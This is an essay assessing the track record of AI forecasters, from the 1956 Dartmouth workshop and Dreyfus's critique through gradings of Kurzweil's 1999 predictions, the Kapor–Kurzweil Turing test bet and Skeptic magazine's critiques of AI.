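# How well skeptics, critics and enthusiasts forecast the deep learning era

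## How a forecasting record is judged, and AI's broken promises before 2000

People have forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) for as long as the field has existed. Between 2000 and 2020, skeptics expected AI to progress more slowly than its promoters said. Enthusiasts expected fast progress and mostly welcomed it, while alarmed forecasters took powerful AI seriously and expected grave danger from it. Many skeptics argued that newer promises deserved less belief because AI's founders had promised thinking machines within a few decades and the machines had not come. By December 2026 enough time has passed to check many of these forecasts and to see whether relying on that history made people more or less accurate.

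Deep learning determined whether many of these forecasts came true. It means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs improve, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. Two results matter most. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep network in ImageNet, a contest in labeling photographs, and won by a wide margin. Deep learning soon became the dominant method in AI. In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It had 175 billion adjustable numbers, over 100 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. According to the AI Index (2021), a yearly survey of the field, GPT-3 could do tasks nobody had explicitly trained it for, after seeing few examples or none. GPT-2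 mostly could not. Someone forecasting in 2005 had seen neither result, and someone forecasting in 2015 had seen only the first.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster who gives probabilities can earn credit in two ways. One is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen: of all the events given 70%, about 70% should occur. The other is accuracy, which means putting high probabilities on what happens and low ones on what doesn't. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

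Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose that in 2010 someone made these three (invented) forecasts:

| Forecast for the end of 2020 | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program beats a world champion at Go | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
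| Most hotels use robots to fold laundry | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| A program passes a bar exam | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.41, and dividing by three gives a score of about 0.14. This is better than the 0.25 the forecaster would have scored by saying 50% every time. But confident mistakes raise the score sharply. If the Go forecast had been wrong, its squared gap would have been 0.81 and the overall score about 0.40, much worse than saying 50% every time.

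Three forecasts are far too few to show calibration. Perfect calibration is also easy to achieve without telling us anything, as when someone gives a 50% chance of heads on each toss of a fair coin. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, uses this example in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, where he looks for lessons in old forecasts that reached ten or more years ahead. He found it hard to learn much from them, mainly because few could be scored. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is clear enough to score. But a 1964 forecast that automation would have reached "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is too vague, because it's unclear whether a chess program would count, or a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else.

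Missing probabilities make a forecasting record as hard to judge as vague words do. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good record if they gave each one a 50% chance and a poor one if they gave each 90%, but most people gave no probability. Public claims about AI are often even harder to judge because they lack a date. For example, a claim that something will not happen "in the foreseeable future" can never be proved wrong.

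Most of the claims people made about AI can't be given a Brier score, so they have to be judged more roughly. The record usually shows whether AI did more or less than the person expected, and roughly how large the error was. A ten-year forecast that comes true in year twelve is a much smaller mistake than one that comes true in year forty. The stated reason can often be checked too. Someone might say that machines will never translate well because they cannot grasp context. If machines later translate well, that reason was a bad guide, whether or not they grasp context. A person who was right for a reason that turned out false deserves less trust on the next question.

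Checking a forecaster's reasons sometimes means turning an argument into a testable claim. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) does this with the philosopher J. R. Lucas's 1961 argument that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognize the truth of a certain statement about itself. As it stands, that argument puts no limit on what a machine can do, so Armstrong and his colleagues extract the weaker but testable claim that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. They warn that this kind of rewriting makes it easy to soften claims by people one favors and exaggerate those of opponents. They also judge forecasters by what they wrote at the time and ignore later clarifications, because people misremember their own forecasts in their own favor.

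A capability forecast is about what a system will be able to do in a test or demonstration, while a deployment forecast is about how widely people will use it or what it will replace. One can come true decades before the other. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", and critics have quoted the line ever since. Muehlhauser (2016), in a separate study of early AI predictions, went back to the original and found that Simon was making both kinds of forecast. Simon expected that machines would "technologically" be able to do anything, but that "economically" people would keep the jobs where their relative advantage was greatest, such as handling rough physical surroundings and serving other people face to face. His capability forecast was badly wrong, but his deployment forecast was much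 more modest than the quotation suggests.

### The first wave, 1956 to 1973

Artificial intelligence got its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. The organizers proposed that ten men spend two months trying to get machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these. Armstrong and colleagues think this plan looked quite sensible then, though it looks absurd in hindsight. The organizers had built computers and solved hard problems with simple models. Computers could already do calculations that had required highly trained people, and nobody yet had good reason to suspect that reading an English sentence would be harder for them.

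The forecasts that followed were bolder. In a 1957 talk Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. The chess prediction largely came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The mathematician I. J. Good made several dated forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". In 1962 he guessed that an explosion of machine-made science would come in 1978. By 1970 he was guessing 1994, give or take ten years, for a machine far beyond any human mind. Marvin Minsky, who later ran the AI group at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

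The most extravagant quotation of the period is probably unreliable. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying this. Muehlhauser gives other reasons to doubt the article. Another researcher whom Darrach visited said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context, and Darrach misspelled the name of the robot he was describing, greatly exaggerated its abilities, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later said he had thought at the time that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky saying so dates from 1981, so his recollection is not solid evidence either.

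These men were probably not typical of the field. The only survey from the time, conducted in 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. So even near the peak of the excitement, about three-quarters of these researchers did not expect human-level AI (AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can) by 1992.

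Some well-placed people had expressed doubts earlier. At a 1961 panel, Minsky was offering bets on what an IBM computer of the day might do with better programming, and John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the Dartmouth organizers, suggested that recognizing patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which many components together produce the result and no single one does a simple, describable job, which is a fair description of a neural network. He did not expect imitating nerve cells to produce spectacular results within the next decade or two, and he was right about that too.

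### Dreyfus's critique

The most substantial attack came from the philosopher Dreyfus (1965) in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Two years before Simon's predictions fell due, the paper compared them with what programs could do. The chess program that Simon had built with Allen Newell and Clifford Shaw had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. A reviewer had claimed that a geometry program found a proof the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, around the year 300. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and had mostly learned how hard it was. In each area Dreyfus saw early, dramatic success on easy cases followed by unexpected difficulty. He compared calling these successes progress toward human intelligence to saying that the first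 man to climb a tree was on his way to the moon.

This part of Dreyfus's argument rests on a track record, but he also gave a reason to expect programs to fall short. He pointed out that chess players notice an undefended rook without checking every piece in turn. The whole board makes one corner look interesting, and only then do they start to work through moves. Dreyfus argued that people rely on three abilities that a step-by-step program lacks: using information at the edge of attention, telling what is essential in a problem from what is accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. On this basis he sorted intelligent activity into four areas. He thought programs could handle the first two, rote association and simple formal problems like tic-tac-toe, but would get only a little way with the third, complex formal problems like chess. The fourth, everyday activity without fixed rules, was out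 of their reach, and it included natural language and the recognition of varied or distorted patterns.

AI researchers reacted badly. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" Later reviewers judged Dreyfus more favorably. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics but concluded that Dreyfus's points about 1960s methods were "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". Armstrong and colleagues agree, and are more impressed because Dreyfus had no background in AI.

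But Dreyfus also wrote, wrongly, that "the boundary is near". Deep Blue won at chess largely by the brute calculation of moves that he thought insufficient. Recognizing objects in varied photographs, which the 2012 network did so well, and translating natural language are both among the tasks he thought digital computers could not do. In Dreyfus's defense, he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer running hand-written symbolic rules, as Muehlhauser notes, and he allowed that a quite different machine, with the brain as its only known model, might succeed. Deep learning drops the hand-written rules and borrows loosely from the brain, but it still runs on digital computers, which Dreyfus had told people to stop counting on. I think he was right about the methods of his day but wrong to infer from their failings a limit on what digital computers could do.

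It is also easier to pick out Dreyfus in hindsight than it was in 1965, when a reader could have chosen another critic, the librarian Mortimer Taube. Taube had published a critique in 1961 that relied on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof. Muehlhauser found it so unpersuasive that he stopped reading after four chapters.

### Expert systems and the AI winters

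An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall after promises are not kept. Popular histories usually count two. They date the first from about 1974, after a 1966 American report had ended most US funding for machine translation and a 1973 British report by the mathematician James Lighthill had done similar harm to AI research in Britain. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes this in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*. Money got tighter at a few famous laboratories, but membership of the main American computing society's AI group grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978, during the supposed winter. Membership measures interest rather than results, so this growth is compatible with the founders' promises having failed, but it makes it harder to say that the failure drove people out of the field.

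The second winter, which nobody disputes, followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. The most prominent was XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to work out the parts needed for each customer's order. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Startups multiplied, Japan announced a ten-year plan for intelligent computers, and the American military responded with its own program, which included a self-driving vehicle.

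Researchers saw trouble coming. At a 1984 panel, Drew McDermott of Yale sketched a worst case in which the vehicles fail to roll, the companies lose interest and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". Some people were already calling this an "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter, and by the end of the decade it had more or less happened. Haigh's sequel, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, explains why expert systems disappointed commercially. XCON worked, but in 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, and few other companies could afford anything similar. The software was supposed to replace experts, but it required firms to hire new ones. Expert systems did work within narrow limits, but the forecast of their deployment was wrong.

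Neural networks also disappointed. In a 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich gave two sentences to learning programs that start from a random network, saying that "none of them have met with any degree of success". Later in the 1980s, a training method called backpropagation revived hopes for neural networks. The 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* recalls that it too fell short of what its advocates expected. That paper describes the winning 2012 network, which was trained with backpropagation.

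### What the old predictions add up to

Muehlhauser concluded that predictions of human-level AI within a few decades were concentrated in the first wave, from 1956 to 1973. After that, most experts seem to have learned from the failures and stopped making them. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow programs that companies could sell, and even excited magazine articles of the time warned that anything much more capable was years away. The collection of published forecasts he used contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated computer power toward estimates of the brain's, and had little to do with expert systems.

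The best-known statistical study of AI predictions, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), used an earlier version of that collection. They started with 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster had given a range. The years varied widely, and forecasts were commonly fifty years apart. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could test fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data did not support the popular joke that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from death. There was more support for another joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, since 34 of the 95 predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern, which suggests that newer forecasters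 might be making the same mistake as earlier ones.

None of this surprised the two authors, because experts do well when they get quick feedback on their guesses, and nobody forecasting human-level AI gets any. Many forecasters also assumed that enough computing power would produce AI, without showing that no new ideas were needed, and it is very hard to predict when new ideas will come.

The study's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, so some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala publicly acknowledged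 the error. Armstrong then split the data by group again and found differences. Of the predictions by people working specifically on human-level AI, 54% fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 47% for futurists. The data are limited, but the people working on human-level AI do seem to have been the most optimistic about it.

Another problem with the collection is that it draws heavily on a few groups. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts in the edited version came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists (5 forecasts), a close-knit set of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s (18), and people whom one blogger, Alexander Kruel, interviewed in 2011 and 2012 (23). Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit with roots among those same futurists, did the searching and may well have found the forecasts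 that were easiest for them to find. A search through the machine learning community might have turned up a rather different set. The collection is decent evidence that dated predictions of human-level AI have been scattered and often wrong, but we can't use it to estimate how often AI researchers in general were wrong, because most of them never published a date.

### The hype discount

Many people have concluded from this history that claims about AI's future should be discounted because earlier claims of the same kind failed. This rule can be called the hype discount. Muehlhauser had encountered the view often enough to make it the starting point of his study, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell stated a version of it in 2018.

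To discount a new claim, a forecaster takes a set of similar past claims (the reference class), finds how often they came true (the base rate), and moves their own probability for the new claim toward that figure. If a promoter gives a 60% chance to some achievement within ten years, and one in ten comparable promises came true on time, the forecaster ends up somewhere between 10% and 60%. For a claim with a date but no probability, the discount means expecting a later date.

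The person using the rule must decide how far to move and which past claims count as similar. Good's and Simon's forecasts of general machine intelligence form a small reference class, drawn mostly from a single generation. Adding claims about the expert-systems companies and neural networks of the 1980s makes a larger class, which includes both forecasts about thinking machines and sales pitches for software to configure computer orders.

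## Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had worked on machines that recognize text and speech, published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. The book included long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029, covering AI, virtual reality, medicine, schools and many other subjects. Around 2000, few forecasts seemed more likely to be exaggerated. Because Kurzweil gave dates, other people have been able to grade his predictions, and the grades range from 7% to 86%.

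Kurzweil extrapolated from the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys, which had been growing exponentially. A quantity that doubles every two years, for example, grows about a thousandfold in twenty. Kurzweil expected even faster growth, with the doubling time itself shrinking, because he thought each generation of technology speeds up the making of the next. He called this the law of accelerating returns. To apply it to AI, he estimated the brain's capacity at 20 quadrillion calculations per second and predicted that a $4,000 computer would reach it in 2019.

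Kurzweil thought substantial progress in software was necessary as well as better hardware, and he expected much of it to come from reverse-engineering the brain, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the argument in his 2005 book. From the same curves, he predicted a "singularity" in the mid-2040s, when the computing capacity built each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005, an idea that organized skeptics mocked.

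For 2009, Kurzweil predicted that people would dictate most text to computers and that driverless cars would be in use, mostly on highways. By 2019, he expected reliable household robots everywhere, processors made of carbon nanotubes, virtual reality with a fully convincing sense of touch, and wide use of neural networks. For 2029, he predicted a life expectancy of 120 and a machine that passes the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with people and a computer and try to tell which is the computer.

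### The gradings

Kurzweil's own assessment was the most generous. He found 102 of 108 predictions correct in one count and 127 of 147 (86%) in another. The 127 included 12 that were off by a year or two.

Stuart Armstrong wanted a more independent check, so for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) he had nine volunteers grade 172 predictions for 2009 as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Of their grades, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, was harsher, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. He thought even 30% was much better than chance, because these were not yes-or-no questions that a guesser would get half right.

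In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, and 34 assessors gave 3,078 grades to 105 statements. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020), Armstrong asked them to judge the world as it was in 2019, before the pandemic, and to ignore how trivial a statement was. Kurzweil did much worse this time. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 52% of the grades were false, 15% weakly false, 12% weakly true and 12% true.

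The programmer Dan Luu, who reviewed several well-known futurists' records in 2022, gave the harshest grade. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had repeated the 86% figure in an article and cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu retrieved the list as it stood when the article came out and found that 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate were correct, or 7%. Including a few borderline cases raised the count to 7 of 62.

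| Grader | Date of the predictions | Number | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% of grades, with "weakly true" |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% of grades, with "weakly true" |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 2019 | 105 | 24% of grades, with "weakly true" |
| Luu | Various, up to 2019 | 59 | 7% |

### Why the grades differ so much

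The grades differ partly because the graders used different lists. Kurzweil's 86% covers predictions for 2009, while the Wikipedia list extends to predictions for 2019, which were much less accurate. Luu showed that the evidence Diamandis cited did not support the 86% figure, but did not show that only 7% of Kurzweil's own 147 predictions came true. Even so, Luu thinks no full survey of the predictions could come close to 86%, and the volunteers' results support that view.

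Scores also depend heavily on how a grader divides up a sentence. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this wrong because only the book-sized computers came true. Splitting a sentence into separate predictions can help a forecaster. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the 2013 volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, but felt uneasy about giving credit for the second.

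Kurzweil's score also depends on whether near misses get partial credit. Luu counts "weakly true" as false, since the prediction as written did not come true. He also objects to adding up all the grades, because assessors could skip statements. Averaging the grades for each 2019 statement instead gives only 3 of the 105 that round to "true", but 14 have "true" as their most common grade. His score could therefore be 3% or 13%, depending on the method, even before deciding whether to count near misses.

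Luu thinks Kurzweil rounded up both in making his forecasts and in grading them. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding "almost a half a year every year" to human life spans, and would add more than a year every year within a decade. The actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from reducing early deaths. On computing, Kurzweil extrapolated from the shape of the curve and paid little attention to what was producing it. He projected ever faster growth at a time when, Luu recalls, undergraduates were being taught that the old rate of improvement was about to end.

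### Did the AI predictions do better?

Armstrong also released the average grade for each 2019 statement in *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores*. The worst-rated statements were about virtual reality. The assessors were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they called false. Two of these were that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into people's eyes, and that an all-enveloping sense of touch would be widely available and fully convincing. The two best-rated statements, which had little to do with AI or virtual reality, were that an underclass would still exist and that people would use near-unbreakable encryption while databases stored their every move.

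Luu's verdicts on individual predictions are more informative about AI. At least three of the few he accepted depended on software for speech or language: spoken commands to computers, glasses that turn speech into text for deaf people, and better machine translation. He wasn't impressed by them. Spoken commands worked badly in 2009, and he thought it meant little to predict "much higher quality" translation in twenty years. But the more ambitious hardware predictions did worse. Silicon was still the standard material for chips in 2019, and cables had not disappeared.

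Kurzweil's prediction most relevant to deep learning was that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked it wrong. Neural networks were in wide use by then, but genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a kind of simulated evolution, never became very important. Luu's verdict is correct for the prediction as written, but in 1999 it would have been far more useful to know that neural networks would succeed than that genetic algorithms would not. Kurzweil also predicted that interest in both would be growing by 2009, which was too early, since interest in neural networks surged only after the 2012 ImageNet result.

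Kurzweil was much less accurate about how people would use AI. He predicted that by 2019 computers would do most of the driving, simulated teachers most of the teaching, and simulated people most of the talking in business transactions. None of this had happened. His AI predictions were better than those about virtual reality and exotic hardware when judged on capability, but about as bad when judged on deployment. In 2020, a commenter on Armstrong's first grading made a similar observation, writing that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software, where several predictions had come true only in the previous few years.

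Some of the misses were also off by only a few years. Luu judged that virtual artists had not emerged in all fields of the arts by 2019, but within a few years programs were producing pictures, songs and stories on request. Kurzweil also predicted that by 2019 a growing number of people would believe their computers were conscious, while experts disagreed. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, complains of a "growing chorus" of people who believe this and insists that AIs feel nothing.

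### The bet on the Turing test

Kurzweil's most important prediction for 2029 is that a machine will have passed the Turing test by then. In *Bet 1* (2002), the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would. The stakes are $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out demanding rules. Three judges each interview a computer and three people by text message, spending two hours on each candidate, for a total of 24 hours. To pass, the computer must be taken for a human by at least two judges. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. Either man can call for a session early if he pays for it, and a final one is due in 2029.

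In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman drew publicity for supposedly passing the Turing test, but Kurzweil did not claim it as a success for his prediction. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript of his own conversation with it, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

Much better evidence came from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), which reports two randomized experiments, one with 126 undergraduates and one with 158 people recruited online. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then picked which one was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had instructions to act like an introverted young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it 73% of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions, got 56%. Without the persona,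 GPT-4.5 got 36% and LLaMa-3.1 got 38%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, got 23%, which suggests that the judges were not just guessing.

Five minutes is short, so the researchers added a fifteen-minute experiment to the journal version, Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that judges picked LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, the same as in the five-minute test, and the newer GPT-5 59%. In a Finnish experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges also performed at chance. Over 36 games, 17 final judgments were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, although the researchers had expected Finnish language and culture to make the test harder for the machine.

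Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) found the opposite in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, which set no time limit and followed Turing's description more closely. Only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a human. GPT-4 is an older model, so the result doesn't show that a current one would fail. But it is a reason not to treat a fifteen-minute chat as equivalent to two hours with a judge Kapor helped choose.

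The bet appears to be unsettled, with no public report of an official session. Forecasters on the website Metaculus have put Kurzweil's chances of winning at 85%, on a question that Barnett (2020) posted as *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), about a tougher test, has produced an estimate of May 2029, the same year Kurzweil chose in 1999.

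It's less clear what passing the Turing test would prove. Bergen, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, points out that AI already answers many questions faster and more accurately than people do, and that the successful models won by making humanlike mistakes. A judge might now identify a machine because its answers are too accurate. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that some people accept that language models have passed but still deny that they are intelligent. Kurzweil meant the test to measure human-level intelligence, but by 2026 it partly measures how well a machine can act human.

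### Karnofsky and Luu on futurists

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, argued against dismissing long-range forecasting altogether because of records like Kurzweil's, as critics often do. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had claimed that AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply was that people who make such claims are usually wrong. He commissioned the research firm Arb to grade predictions from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, which avoided selecting people for having been right. Excluding ambiguous cases and near misses, 44% of Asimov's predictions reaching at least thirty years ahead were correct, compared with 47% of Clarke's and 32% of Heinlein's.

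Karnofsky thought this was about what one would expect from thoughtful people making casual guesses. He rated Kurzweil somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", with predictions that were too aggressive overall but included some notable hits. He added that Kurzweil will look prescient and a little early if AI does transform the century.

Luu replied that Karnofsky had also rounded up, and that near misses should count as misses. If all the ambiguous cases did too, the three writers' rates would fall to 35%, 40% and 28%. Some of the "correct" predictions were hardly predictions, including a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sports. Luu found better forecasts among people with detailed knowledge of their subject, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his 2004 predictions right, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s. He picked these examples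 from memory, as he admits, so they don't show how often experts get things right.

Luu's more serious charge was that Karnofsky's AI forecasts repeated the futurists' mistake. They relied on a report that gave a better than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about 50% by 2055, and its result depended heavily on a guess about how much cheaper computing would become. Luu thought that attaching probabilities to such a guess made it look more rigorous than it was. He has the stronger argument about grading, and his complaint about the guess is fair. But as of December 2026 the report's dates look too late, if anything. Critics of a weak method can be wrong about the direction of its error, though Luu did not claim that AI would take longer.

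### Wrong on most details, close on the main one

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did badly when scored by percentage correct, but that score gives a prediction about nanotubes the same weight as one about human-level AI. His prediction that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, made three decades ahead, looks likely to be right or only a few years early. If a machine passes the full test in 2031, Kapor will win the bet, but people who planned around Kurzweil's date will have been much better prepared than those who expected no such machine for generations.

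Skeptics can object that Kurzweil was lucky, since someone who makes hundreds of bold predictions will get a few right, and admirers can pick those out afterwards. Luu makes a version of this point, arguing that Kurzweil's hits on the Wikipedia list tended to be dull ones, such as continued economic growth, which did not depend on his theory. The Turing test forecast is harder to dismiss as luck, because Kurzweil bet on it in 2002, long before anyone knew how it would turn out, and the Hungarian news site ma.hu reported in September 2026 that he still stood by 2029. He did change his forecast about life spans, moving its date from 2011 to 2029 by 2016.

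His reasons were only partly right. Language models came from training networks to predict text, and reverse-engineering the brain, which he was counting on, contributed little. But cheaper computing mattered a great deal because it let people train much larger networks. It does much less to make headsets comfortable or get roads rebuilt, and it has not stopped people from aging. A reader in 1999 who discounted all of Kurzweil's predictions equally would have been right about most of them but far too skeptical of the one about AI.

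## Skeptic magazine and the organized skeptics

The organized skeptics who mocked Kurzweil's singularity belong to a movement of magazines, societies, blogs and podcasts devoted to debunking. Its main American magazines include Skeptical Inquirer and Skeptic, whose founding publisher is the historian of science Michael Shermer. They usually cover psychics, UFOs and quack medicine. In 2017, Skeptic's *Volume 22 Number 2* ran a special section on the dangers of AI alongside articles about Area 51, chemtrails and a worthless medical device from the early nineteenth century.

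Many of these writers thought prophecies about AI resembled religion. Shermer explained why in his January 2012 Scientific American column, *In the Year 9595*, writing that his "baloney-detection alarm" goes off whenever a soothsayer expects the biggest event in human history to happen in the soothsayer's own lifetime. The science journalist John Horgan wrote in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* that he knew smart Catholics and Buddhists too, but that their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation more credible. The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, called Kurzweil "just another Deepak Chopra", after the alternative-medicine author.

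A forecast that matches people's hopes deserves scrutiny, but it can still be true. The suspicion of wishful thinking also didn't fit most of the forecasters Armstrong and Sotala could check in their collection, because they had not predicted that AI would arrive close to the end of their own expected lives.

### Kassan's case against AI in 2006

Skeptic had already published a much more detailed attack, Peter Kassan's *A.I. Gone Awry*, in 2006. Kassan had spent his career in software companies. He was responding to the news that Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, had founded a company to reach human-level AI by studying the brain. Kassan argued that the whole field was failing, whether researchers built neural networks, wrote programs that manipulate symbols, or made robots. In June 2016 the blog post *A Skeptical View of AI* (2016) still called the article "pretty good".

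Kassan relied heavily on the field's record. The Dartmouth organizers had asked for ten people and two months, and fifty years later tens of thousands of people had worked on the problem. He wrote that AI had produced "nothing but promises and failures" in that time, whereas within fifty years of the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, airlines were carrying passengers and pilots had broken the sound barrier.

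The comparison is unfair because the Wrights had a working airplane in 1903 and the Dartmouth organizers had only a proposal. Inventors had been trying to fly for much longer than fifty years before the Wrights succeeded, and a skeptic in 1900 could have cited their failures just as Kassan cited AI's.

He also argued from the complexity of the brain. He estimated that the human cortex has a thousand trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and that describing each one would take at least ten thousand numbers. An artificial network uses one number per connection. Kassan wrote that a typical network had no more than 64 inputs, and that even a network with three layers of 64 units could have at most about 17 million connections. He concluded that the cortex was at least 600 billion times more complicated than any artificial network yet devised.

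His picture of neural networks was out of date. Yann LeCun's 1998 network for reading handwritten digits had 1,024 inputs, one for each pixel of a 32-by-32 image. The 17 million is simply a mistake. In the network Kassan described, each pair of neighboring layers has 64 × 64 connections between them, and the output units have another 2,016 among themselves:

(2 × 64 × 64) + (64 × 63 / 2) = 10,208

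Multiplying four 64s together gives about 17 million, so he seems to have multiplied where he should have added. The correct figure makes artificial networks look even simpler, so the error didn't help his case. The claim about inputs was more misleading, because it gave readers the impression that neural networks were toys.

Comparing a network's complexity with the brain's turned out to be a poor way to predict what the network could do. By Kassan's arithmetic, the cortex is still about 57 million times more complicated than GPT-3, yet GPT-3 could write fluent English.

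### Programs, computing power and scale

Kassan then asked how anyone could write a program as complicated as a brain. If each synapse needed only one line of code, the program would be 25 million times the size of Microsoft Windows, and the chance of finishing it would be "effectively zero". He acknowledged that the program itself might be fairly simple, with all the complexity in the data, but he thought the distinction between program and data was unimportant.

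The failure rate of large software projects was the wrong base rate for neural networks, because people write a fairly short program and training fills in the numbers.

Kassan made a similar mistake about testing. He argued that a network reading an eight-by-eight grid of black and white squares was impossible to test, because the grid can form more than 18 quintillion patterns. Nobody can test a network on every pattern, but researchers test it on a sample of examples kept out of the training data, much as a pollster questions a sample of voters. He had a better point about repairs. When a network makes errors, there is no faulty line of code for a programmer to find, and this is still a serious problem.

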